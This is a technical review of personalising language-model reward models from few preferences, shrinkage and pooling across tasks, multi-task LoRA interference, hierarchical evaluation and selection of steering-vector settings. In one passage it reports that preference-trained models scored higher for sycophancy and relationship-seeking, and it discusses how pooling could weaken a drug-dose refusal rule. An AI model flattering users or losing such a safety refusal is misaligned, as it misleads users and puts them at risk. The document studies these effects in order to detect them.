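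A choice is a single binary answer, so it carries much less information than a contrastive pair does for steering. If two responses differ by one unit on a single base reward, the choice is at best as informative as a measurement with noise variance 4. If people's weights have variance 1 around the average, the small-area formula puts a weight of 0.56 on the person's own data after five choices. If the same differences are spread evenly over six base rewards, that weight falls to about 0.17, so most of a newcomer's estimate should still come from other people.

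### PReF and the choice of questions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method that learns more from each question by choosing it based on the person's earlier answers. PReF arranges the training choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition of this table gives starting values for each person's weights and the base rewards, and maximum likelihood refines them. For a new person, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and fits the weights by logistic regression, with a penalty that pulls them toward zero.

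It then asks about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given what it knows about the weights. For pairs with differences of equal length, this is the one with the largest value of

$$\Delta^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta,\qquad H=\beta I+\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\Delta_j\Delta_j^{\top}$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of choice $j$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the first answer gives no information about the direction (1, 2), so the next question would compare a reply that is somewhat briefer and much warmer with one that is neither. With questions chosen this way, 15 answers gave the same performance as more than 40 answers to random questions.

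After five answers from a new person, PReF predicted their choices better than a standard reward model trained on everyone's data. Separate models for each person needed about 25 times as many answers to match PReF. But the people in these tests were simulated. In one data set, GPT-4o played 84 people who each had two traits, such as a preference for formal or humorous replies, and made 100 choices as each person.

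The other data set used prompts and profiles from PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 real people in 75 countries. PReF needs people to judge the same pairs of responses, but PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o read the profiles and make the choices. These results measure how well PReF predicts the choices GPT-4o made on the participants' behalf.

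In a small test of PReF, 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, each compared 15 pairs of replies so that PReF could learn their weights. They then compared 15 more pairs, each containing GPT-4o's default reply and a revision chosen for that volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). They did not compare it with a revision chosen for the average volunteer, so part of this success may come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

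### LoRe and simulated people

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Because weights can't be negative, two people with opposite tastes need different base rewards. For a new person, LoRe keeps the base rewards fixed and finds the weights that best fit that person's own choices. It doesn't penalize weights for differing from the average person's, so it shares information across people only through the base rewards.

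One test of LoRe uses PersonalLLM, a data set in which ten existing reward models score eight responses to each prompt. Each simulated person is represented by a random set of weights on the ten models, and the response with the highest weighted score counts as preferred over the one with the lowest. LoRe learned from 45 choices by each of 1,000 simulated people, then from nine choices by each of 1,000 new ones. In the most diverse version of the test, it correctly predicted 93.3% of the new people's choices, compared with 86.4% for a single shared reward model.

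PersonalLLM meets LoRe's assumption by construction, because every simulated person's reward is a weighted sum of the rewards from ten models, with weights that sum to one. The simulated people are also perfectly consistent. In the most diverse version, nearly all of a person's weight falls on a single reward model, so a method only has to identify one of ten types from nine choices. This resembles the cluster case in the theory of small tasks, where a new task needs few examples. Newer work still commonly uses simulated people. For example, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its personalised reward model on PersonalLLM and two other data sets with constructed preferences.

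### Keeping uncertainty about the weights

LoRe and PReF represent a person by one best set of weights, whether it rests on three choices or 30. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent a person by a normal distribution in a space of possible tastes. A network reads each comparison and outputs a guess $m_j$ about the person's position, with a variance $s_j^2$. The method combines the guesses, coordinate by coordinate, giving more weight to the more certain ones:

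$$\mu_i=\frac{\sum_j m_j/s_j^2}{\sum_j 1/s_j^2},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac{1}{\sum_j 1/s_j^2}$$

If one comparison gives a position of 1 with variance 1, and another gives 3 with variance 4, the combined estimate is 1.4 with variance 0.8. The variance would still be 0.8 if the second comparison had given 30, so it reflects how much evidence there is but not whether the evidence agrees.

Each base reward also has a normal distribution in this space, and a person gives more weight to the base rewards whose distributions are closer to their own. All the base rewards then contribute to the prediction. If their weighted average favours one response by $\mu_\Delta$ and their opinions have variance $\sigma_\Delta^2$, the predicted probability is

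$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right)$$

For example, suppose one base reward scores a response 3 points above the alternative and another, equally weighted, scores it 1 point below. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a probability of 0.73 that the response is preferred, but the disagreement between the rewards lowers that probability to 0.65.

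On real PRISM choices, the variational method improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.084 with a shared reward model to 0.027. The shared model was badly overconfident. Its average log loss was 0.686, compared with 0.635 for the variational method and 0.693 for predicting 50% every time. Scaling down the shared model's confidence might achieve part of this improvement and would be a useful control.

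### What remains with real people

PRISM has become the main source of real data for these studies. According to *PEARL* (2026), it is the only public data set in which people both rate several responses to the same prompt on a numerical scale and describe their preferences in a survey. A second source, TL;DR, contains workers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts and identifies the worker who made each choice.

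The table shows accuracy on choices by people left out of the main training. In each cell, the first number is for one reward model shared by everyone and the second is for the personalised method. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe and tested their own method, which uses MAML to learn shared starting weights.

| Study | Personalised method | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (real) | PRISM (real) |
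|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | LoRe | 86.4 → 93.3 | 64.3 → 66.7 | 61.0 → 71.0 |
| Cai and colleagues | LoRe | – | 68.2 → 68.8 | 64.2 → 63.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | Common starting weights | – | 68.2 → 69.5 | 64.2 → 64.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | LoRe | 90.5 → 88.6 | 60.4 → 61.0 | 60.2 → 59.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Variational | 90.5 → 95.1 | 60.4 → 62.4 | 60.2 → 61.6 |

The TL;DR tests have 20 new workers with 50 choices each. The PRISM tests have more than 600 new people, each with about four choices in the study by Bose and colleagues and about ten in the study by Lee and colleagues.

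Neither rerun reproduced LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM. The rerun by Cai and colleagues is closer to the original, since it filtered people in the same way and also averaged over 20 random splits. In that rerun, LoRe did slightly worse than the shared model. Apart from the original LoRe result, personalisation changed accuracy on PRISM by between −1.1 and +1.4 points. The variational method gained 1.4 points on PRISM, compared with 4.6 on simulated people. On TL;DR, where each new worker supplied far more choices, personalisation always raised accuracy, by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

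PReF was also less accurate for new people in the tests by Lee and colleagues. On PersonalLLM, it predicted 94.4% of choices by people in the training set but only 81.1% for new people, well below the shared model. The tests gave PReF nine choices from each new person but did not let it select the questions, which is one of its main advantages.

Other work has also found that complete pooling performs well on real data. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) selected PRISM choices on which existing models disagreed, so that personal taste would matter more. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a shared reward model still scored 64.3%, while three earlier personalised methods scored 54% to 58%. The shared model had an advantage because it trained on a larger, unfiltered set of choices. Adding written portraits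 of the users to the shared model did not help, giving a score of 63.1%.

Methods that share no information across people do worst. In *EXACT* (2026), separate LoRA reward models for ten PRISM users, with about 20 choices each, scored roughly 50% to 59%, where guessing would score 50%.

The tests by Cai and colleagues suggest that personal weights need pooling too. Their method scored 63.1% when it learned each person's weights separately and 64.9% when it used common starting weights. But as in Meta-LoRA, the inner loop may have had little effect, because its single step changes each weight by only about 0.001. Much of the gain may come from a better shared model. Scoring newcomers with the starting weights alone would show how much their own answers add.

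Real people are also less consistent than simulated ones. In *PRISM-X*, a later experiment with PRISM participants, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to both rate and rank the same four conversations. The two orderings had a Kendall correlation of 0.57, so they agreed on about 79% of pairs. This is a rough guide to how well any model could do, and it suggests some room to improve on 65%, though part of that improvement may come from predicting general quality instead of personal taste.

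Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings reflect no stable preference. In PRISM and a second data set, they found that people were inconsistent in systematic ways, and that removing the least consistent raters shifted average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. A personalised model fitted to such ratings could learn how a person uses the scale rather than what they prefer. However, a shared model can average away unusual preferences, so the small average gain does not mean that everyone wants the same thing.

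### From predicting a choice to changing the model

A reward model estimates what someone wants, but the team must still make the language model produce it. One way is to generate several responses and return the one with the highest personal reward. PReF's test with volunteers used this method, as did a test by Lee and colleagues with eight candidates per prompt. The method needs no change to weights or activations, but each answer requires several generations, and it can only choose among responses the unchanged model writes.

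Kirk and colleagues built the shared structure into the model itself. Their system learns a bank of soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the user's text as if they were tokens, and gives person $i$ the combination

$$e_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}V_k$$

where each $V_k$ is a block of ten such vectors that everyone shares. Training adjusts the soft prompts, the personal weights and the language model together to make preferred responses more probable. A second model, trained on the same choices without personal weights, provides the complete-pooling baseline.

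Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants returned to talk with the models without knowing which was which. The table gives results for the personalised model, the pooled model, the original Llama 3.1 8B model and a prompt containing information about the person.

| Model | Chosen as best first reply (%) | Rating compared with the original model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8 | +5.8 |
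| Pooled training | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0 | 0 |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 |

Pooled training provided about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings, and personal weights added 1.5 points. After full conversations, people did not rank the personalised model first significantly more often than the pooled one. Prompting did poorly with small open models, whose prompted replies were also shorter, so this result may not apply to stronger models.

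This is the most direct evidence on the step from preference to behaviour, but it does not test new people, because every participant's earlier ratings were in the training data (about 46 per person on average across PRISM). A new person would get a generic soft prompt until the system had learned their weights.

The experiment also shows that simulated judges are a poor substitute for people here. When GPT-4o played the participants and ranked their actual conversations, it matched a person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings matched their rankings 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o reproduced the broad order of the four models but reversed the personalised and pooled ones, so its rankings gave the wrong result on whether personal weights helped.

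Optimising for people's choices can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. On scales from 1 to 10, the two trained models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the models without this training, and 0.63 points higher for trying to form a relationship with the user. They also wrote longer replies, which people tended to choose.

For steering, the team could fit a separate vector to raise each base reward, then add the vectors in proportion to the editor's weights. This assumes that the vectors' effects add without interfering, which fitting the reward model does not test. The weights also don't determine how strongly to steer. If the editor has a positive weight on warmth and the base reward keeps rising as replies get warmer, the warmest reply always scores best, even if she would find it cloying. The team could use a few of her comparisons on replies steered at different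 strengths to help find where more warmth stops being an improvement.

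## Harm from pooling too much, and how to detect it

Shrinkage lowers the total error over many tasks, but it can raise the error of an unusual one. In the normal model for small areas, a task's own average has noise variance $\sigma^2/n$ and gets the weight $w$. If the task's true value lies at a distance $d$ from the common mean, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of

$$w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-w)^2d^2$$

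With the weight that is best for the group as a whole, this is worse than no pooling whenever

$$d^2>2\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Over-pooling means drawing tasks together so strongly that real differences between them are lost. In the earlier steering example, the behaviours had variance $\tau^2=1$ and a five-pair average had noise variance 4, so pooling harms any behaviour more than $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ from the mean. If the behaviours were normally distributed, only about 1.4% would lie that far out, or on average less than one on a list of 50. A list that mixes tone, format and refusals could easily have more.

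### Eighteen baseball players

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, to see how shrinkage would treat an extreme case. After they transformed the averages to give every player the same noise variance, the James–Stein formula put a weight of 0.209 on each player's own record and 0.791 on the group average.

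Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the other three. He had started at .400 and finished at .346, but the formula predicted .290, barely above the group average. Shrinkage increased his error only slightly, from .054 to .056, but it removed nearly all the evidence that he was exceptional.

Efron and Morris's remedy is the limited-translation rule, which shrinks as usual but caps how far any estimate can move from the player's own average. In their main example, the cap is 0.68 standard errors, whereas the plain formula moved Clemente's estimate by about 1.5. In theory, the cap lowers the worst expected error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of his own average, and it keeps 80% of the reduction in total error that shrinkage provides.

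| Player | First 45 at-bats | Rest of season | Shrinkage | Limited translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .346 | .290 | .351 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .298 | .286 | .329 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .222 | .277 | .287 |
| Munson | .178 | .316 | .244 | .218 |
| Alvis | .156 | .200 | .239 | .194 |

The cap made Clemente's prediction almost exactly right, but it changed the predictions for seven players and improved only two, Clemente's and Alvis's. Thurman Munson had the largest error under every method, and the cap made it worse because he was a good hitter who had started badly. Total error rose to about 5.8 with this cap, though a looser cap of about 0.9 standard errors lowered it to about 4.5.

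An unusual record can come from an unusual player or from luck, and 45 at-bats are too few to tell which. Efron and Morris expected the cap to help Clemente because they knew his record from other years. Similarly, the team knows beforehand that its rule against giving drug doses is unlike the other behaviours, though five pairs may not show this. It can therefore keep the rule out of the pool or give it a tighter cap.

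Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to combining squared error with a normal prior, which treats exceptional cases as nearly impossible. They replace the normal prior with one that has heavier tails. The effect is easiest to see for the most probable value of a task. With noise variance 1, this value differs from the task's own average by the slope of the log prior. At a distance $u$ from the centre, the slope has the size

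$$\frac{u}{\tau^2}\ \ \text{(normal)},\qquad \frac{\sqrt2}{\nu}\ \ \text{(double exponential)},\qquad \frac{2u}{\gamma^2+u^2}\ \ \text{(Cauchy)}$$

where $\tau$, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set the width of each prior. The normal prior pulls harder the farther out a task lies. The double exponential prior pulls with constant force, which amounts to limited translation and matches the unsquared penalty that Duan and Wang use against outlying tasks. The pull of the Cauchy prior fades to nothing for extreme tasks. On the baseball data, heavy-tailed priors moved the extreme players less and also reduced the prediction error, by up to 7%.

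### Joint training of adapters

Sharing one adapter across several tasks can cause the same kind of harm. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on three GLUE tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising duplicate questions and classifying sentiment. Separate rank-8 LoRA adapters averaged 89.9, while one joint adapter averaged 88.4 and scored 1.4 to 1.6 points lower on each task.

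Their method, Ortho-LoRA, looks for conflicts between the tasks' gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ during training. If the inner product of two gradients is negative, a step that helps one task hurts the other, so the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g_i\ \leftarrow\ g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

For example, if $g_i=(1,0)$ and $g_j=(-1,1)$, the corrected $g_i$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_j$. Ortho-LoRA applies the correction to the two LoRA factors separately, because tasks may depend on the same features of the input but need different changes to the output.

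Ortho-LoRA averaged 89.6, recovering 1.2 of the 1.5 points lost to joint training. That is 80% of the gap, although the abstract reports 95%. A larger adapter also helps. Joint training at rank 32 without any correction reached 89.2, which recovers more than half of the gap to the separate rank-8 adapters.

These tasks each have tens of thousands of training examples or more, so pooling had little noise to remove from the separate adapters, and the comparison mostly measures the harm from sharing. With five pairs per task, the reduction in variance could easily outweigh a loss of 1.5 points. Gradients from five pairs are also noisy, so many apparent conflicts between them would be due to chance, and removing those conflicts would discard useful information.

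### Sharing within clusters

A compromise is to share only among similar tasks. In *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, Su, Mo and colleagues (2025) grouped training examples by the similarity of their text and trained one LoRA adapter on each of ten groups. They compared this with one joint adapter and with the average of 256 adapters, each trained on a separate task. The scores are averages over ten reasoning, question-answering and coding benchmarks not used in training.

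| Model | No adapter | One joint adapter | 256 task adapters, averaged | Ten cluster adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5 | 63.1 | 61.9 | 64.9 |

On Phi-3, the joint adapter did worse than no adapter. The clustered adapters did best on both models. The full method, TC-LoRA, also factorises the ten adapters jointly to separate what they share from what is specific to each, but this added only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

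The clusters may outperform the full set of 256 adapters partly because averaging fewer adapters leaves a stronger change to the model, whatever the tasks have in common. If the adapters are equally long and at right angles to each other, the average of 256 is one sixteenth as long as a single adapter, while the average of ten is about a third as long.

*LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) keeps 260 adapters separate instead of merging them permanently. For each input, it measures how strongly each adapter responds and mixes the 20 strongest, without needing labels. But on a set of difficult reasoning tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, its two versions averaged 38.3 and 40.0, while a simpler method that picks adapters by text similarity and weights them equally averaged 42.5.

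A theorem in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026) gives a condition under which clustering helps. A shared representation, such as the output of a LoRA adapter's first factor, can carry only a limited amount of information, called its capacity. Tasks whose answers overlap can reuse the same information, and Khan calls this overlap "redundancy". The total useful information over all tasks cannot exceed the capacity plus the redundancy. If 50 behaviours each need 2 bits, they need a capacity of at least 100 bits when they are unrelated, but only 60 when they overlap by 40 bits.

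Splitting the tasks into clusters, with the same total capacity divided among them, reduces interference, which Khan defines as the dependence between the tasks' answers that the shared representation leaves unexplained. But tasks in different clusters can no longer share the overlap between them. According to the theorem, clustered sharing beats global sharing exactly when the reduction in interference is larger than the lost overlap.

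The theorem assumes the best possible representation for a given capacity, so it leaves out the noise of learning from few examples. For a team with five pairs per behaviour, that noise is the main reason to share. The theorem therefore explains when a large data set should have several adapters, but the team cannot use it to choose the number of clusters.

Khan tested the idea on a frozen BERT model, with tasks clustered by the similarity of their gradients. In one test, the tasks were to detect 12 emotions in the same texts. At a total rank of 8, the clustered adapters scored 0.821 and a single shared adapter scored 0.708, where guessing would score 0.5. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the shared adapter did no better at higher ranks, scoring 0.596 at rank 24 and 0.682 at rank 32. Those scores had wide margins of error, which suggests unstable training.

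On eight GLUE tasks, the differences were much smaller. At rank 8, clustered adapters scored 0.723, private ones 0.720 and the shared one 0.712. Private adapters had the highest average from rank 16 to rank 64. At rank 64, they scored 0.730, against 0.720 for clustered adapters. Sharing no longer helped once each task had enough capacity of its own, as expected with this much data.

### Well-tuned joint training

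Some of the harm that studies attribute to conflict between tasks may come from poorly tuned joint training. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this on translation from English into pairs of languages. They used the plain method, which minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, $\sum_i w_iL_i$, with fixed weights, and varied the weights to trace the best trade-offs between the two languages. Some choice of fixed weights could match the trade-off reached by each of the five specialised methods they tested, including PCGrad, the gradient correction from which Ortho-LoRA derives.

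Tuning also had a large effect on the scores. When Xin and colleagues simulated studies that try only three widely spaced learning rates, the results varied six to seven times as much with which three they tried as with the random seed. Repeating a run with new seeds, as many studies do, therefore misses most of the uncertainty.

Their test with unequal data is closest to the team's problem. They paired Romanian (610,000 examples) with French (41 million). Fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results on both languages. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did considerably worse on new text. So when a small task was trained beside a large one, the mixing proportion mattered more than removing conflicts.

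Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. They added up the task losses, used standard regularisation, and matched or beat the specialised methods in supervised and reinforcement learning.

Later work still reports gains from reducing conflict between tasks. *Quantifying Task Priority for Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) reports them on most of its vision tasks, using identical architectures. The Ortho-LoRA study reports a gain of 0.7 to 1.3 points at every rank. However, it gives a single learning rate for all methods, and its joint training used equal amounts of data from each task. Xin and colleagues recommend joint training with tuned task weights and a tuned learning rate as the baseline.

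Neither of the 2022 studies shows that sharing is harmless. When two tasks compete, every choice of task weights favours one at the other's expense. Xin and colleagues improved both languages at once only by making the model larger. The team could similarly use a higher rank, or a separate adapter for the behaviour that must not be weakened.

### Rare safety behaviours and minority preferences

None of these adapter experiments included a rare safety behaviour, so the following is inference rather than an experimental result. Most changes on the team's list make the model more accommodating (warmer, less apologetic, willing to answer questions about household chemistry), but the rule against drug doses makes it less accommodating. That rule is therefore an outlier, like Clemente, and pooling would weaken it by moving it toward the other behaviours. A good average score across behaviours can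 hide this loss.

The mean also gives every point the same value, so average scores and squared error treat a slightly cold reply and a dangerous dose alike, although the team would consider the dose a much worse error.

When information is pooled across users, those with a minority preference are outliers. Suppose 45 of 50 users prefer short answers and five need long ones. A shared reward model that always predicts "short" is right for 90% of users and wrong every time for the other five. More data from the majority would only make the model more confident in that prediction.

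Pooling can also turn a small estimation error into a wrong decision. In *Synthesizing Evidence*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied companies that run many small experiments and must decide which changes to release. They simulated seven experiments with ten observations each. Averaged over 1,000 simulations, pooling the estimates raised the total benefit of the released changes. In the one simulation they examine in detail, pooling led to the release of two beneficial changes that separate analysis had missed, but also of a harmful one. A company that cares only about the total benefit should accept this trade, but a team should not if the harmful change would make its model give out drug doses.

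### Testing each behaviour

The team can look for such losses by fitting every behaviour twice, with and without pooling, and comparing the two fits on new prompts. These prompts take less work than contrastive pairs because people only have to grade the model's responses, not write them. Leaving a whole behaviour out of the shared fit tests only whether the other 49 help with a new one, so a method can pass that test while damaging a behaviour that was in the pool.

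Teams should report results for each behaviour alongside the average, but these individual results are very noisy when there are few test prompts. Suppose each behaviour succeeds on 80% of prompts both with and without pooling, and a team tests each version on its own set of ten prompts. The difference between the two measured success rates has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Among 50 behaviours, the worst would appear to drop by about 40 points even though pooling had no effect. Using the same prompts for both versions reduces this noise but does not remove it.

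A real loss on one task can be too small to distinguish from noise. In experiments by Su and colleagues, joint training raised Mistral-7B's average score by 3.6 points but lowered its score on one coding benchmark from 28.0 to 24.4. That benchmark has 164 problems, so the drop amounts to six problems and could be due to chance.

Detecting rare failures takes far more tests. If a model refuses all 20 requests for drug doses, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 requests, all refused. The team should therefore divide its test prompts unevenly, with hundreds for the dose rule and perhaps ten for the rule about bullet points.

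### Hierarchical estimates of the effects

Partial pooling can also make the test results less noisy. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fit hierarchical models to the results of AI evaluations, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. For the team, a suitable model of the probability $p$ that behaviour $j$ succeeds on a prompt would be

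$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\alpha_j+\delta_j\,z,\qquad \delta_j\sim N(\bar\delta,\ \tau_\delta^2)$$

where $z$ is 1 for the pooled intervention and 0 for the separate one. Each behaviour has its own baseline $\alpha_j$ and its own effect of pooling $\delta_j$, and the effects share a common distribution. The fit gives a range of plausible values for every effect instead of a single number. A further term could allow for prompts that are harder than others.

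*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On a benchmark of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. Frequentist methods are another option for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a package that computes frequentist confidence intervals, though its developers consider a Bayesian version a promising direction.

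A hierarchical evaluation has the Clemente problem too, because it shrinks an unusual loss toward the average effect. Suppose the dose refusal succeeds on nine of ten prompts without pooling and five of ten with it, a drop of 40 points with a standard error of about 18. If the other behaviours show no change on average and their true effects have a spread of 10 points, the estimated drop for the refusal shrinks to only 9 points, and a reader who saw only that figure might release the model.

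The chance that refusal fell by more than 5 points is about two in three under the same fit. For a safety behaviour, this probability is a better basis for the decision than the shrunken estimate. The team could also use a heavy-tailed distribution for the effects, or estimate the safety behaviours as a separate group. With 100 prompts in each condition and the same success rates, the estimated drop would be about 30 points, and the choice of model would matter much less.

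### Choosing strength and layer from few examples

A team that chooses a steering vector's strength and layer from a few graded responses can easily fit the noise. If 20 strengths each have a true success rate of 70%, and each is tested on ten prompts with independent errors, the best score will be 94% on average. The team would choose an arbitrary strength and greatly overestimate its success rate. Using the same ten prompts for every strength makes the errors less independent and the overestimate smaller, but the final score still has to come from fresh prompts.

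*SteeringSafety* (2025) uses a grid search to choose the layer and an integer strength from −3 to 3, based on performance on validation examples. It also discards any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. This check protects the model's other behaviours even when the validation score is noisy. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) chooses its strengths using 30 synthetic examples of conflicts over length, language, capital letters, formatting, tone and style.

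At the other extreme, *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) steers at the layer just past the middle of every model. It selects the steering strength once, on one small model and one set of mathematics problems, and reuses it everywhere else. Pooling the settings completely in this way avoids fitting noise, but it gives poor results wherever the best setting is different.

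Partial pooling of the steering strength would be a sensible middle course for the team. It would estimate one curve of quality against strength from all 50 behaviours, then move a behaviour away from the shared optimum only if its own results clearly justify the change. Formatting rules could form a separate group, since they were the main exceptions in Bas and Novak's tests of stronger steering.

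### Predicting good settings from activations

The activations that produce a steering vector also carry some information about how well it will work, before anyone grades a response. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several measures on 38 multiple-choice data sets about personality, truthfulness and safety, with six models. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio,

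$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{+}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{-}}$$

where $\mu$ is the difference-of-means vector, and $\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ are the covariance matrices of the activations for the two kinds of response. They measured steerability as the rate at which the model's preference shifts as the strength increases. Across models and data sets, its correlation with the ratio was 0.76, which corresponds to 58% of the variance, and controlling for the layer or the data set barely lowered it. The result is a correlation in multiple-choice tests, and it does not cover the fluency of longer answers.

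Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used a related measure to choose the layer. They projected the activations onto the steering vector and computed the discriminability index $d'$, which is the distance between the average projections for the two kinds of response, divided by their typical spread. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 test runs per behaviour. They instead tried only the layers with the highest $d'$, on five behaviours and three models. The table gives the median share of the full search's improvement that this shorter search achieved.

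| Setting | Best layer by $d'$ (5 runs) | Best three layers by $d'$ (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, vector averaged over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, vector from just before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, vector from the last token | 33% | 90% |

Some failures don't show in the medians. For survival instinct on Llama-3.1-8B, with the vector averaged over the response, the three chosen layers scored 0.50, while the full search scored 0.76. The test sets had only 50 questions or 32 prompts, so individual results are rough.

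Hundia and colleagues also tested whether the projection of a finished response could show whether steering had worked. In multiple choice, it did so almost perfectly for the three behaviours with high $d'$ and hardly at all for the other two. In free text it was unreliable, so it cannot replace a judge.

Both measures are biased upward when the team computes them from five pairs, because the steering vector partly fits the noise in those pairs. If the two kinds of response vary independently, the bias in the signal-to-noise ratio is about $1/n$ for $n$ pairs, or 0.2 for five, and the team can subtract it. The index $d'$ is more misleading. If the activations contained no trace of the behaviour and their noise spread evenly over 100 directions, five pairs would still give a $d'$ of about 6 or 7. That is within the range of roughly 5 to 10 that Hundia and colleagues found for behaviours with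 reliable projections in the multiple-choice test, where they had 300 pairs per behaviour.

To avoid this, the team can compute the vector from four pairs, project the fifth onto it, and repeat with each pair left out in turn. Five projections per layer are still too few to rank 22 layers for one behaviour. But averaging over all 50 behaviours uses 250 projections per layer, which is enough to choose a few layers for the whole list. Only the behaviours that are clear exceptions then need their own search.
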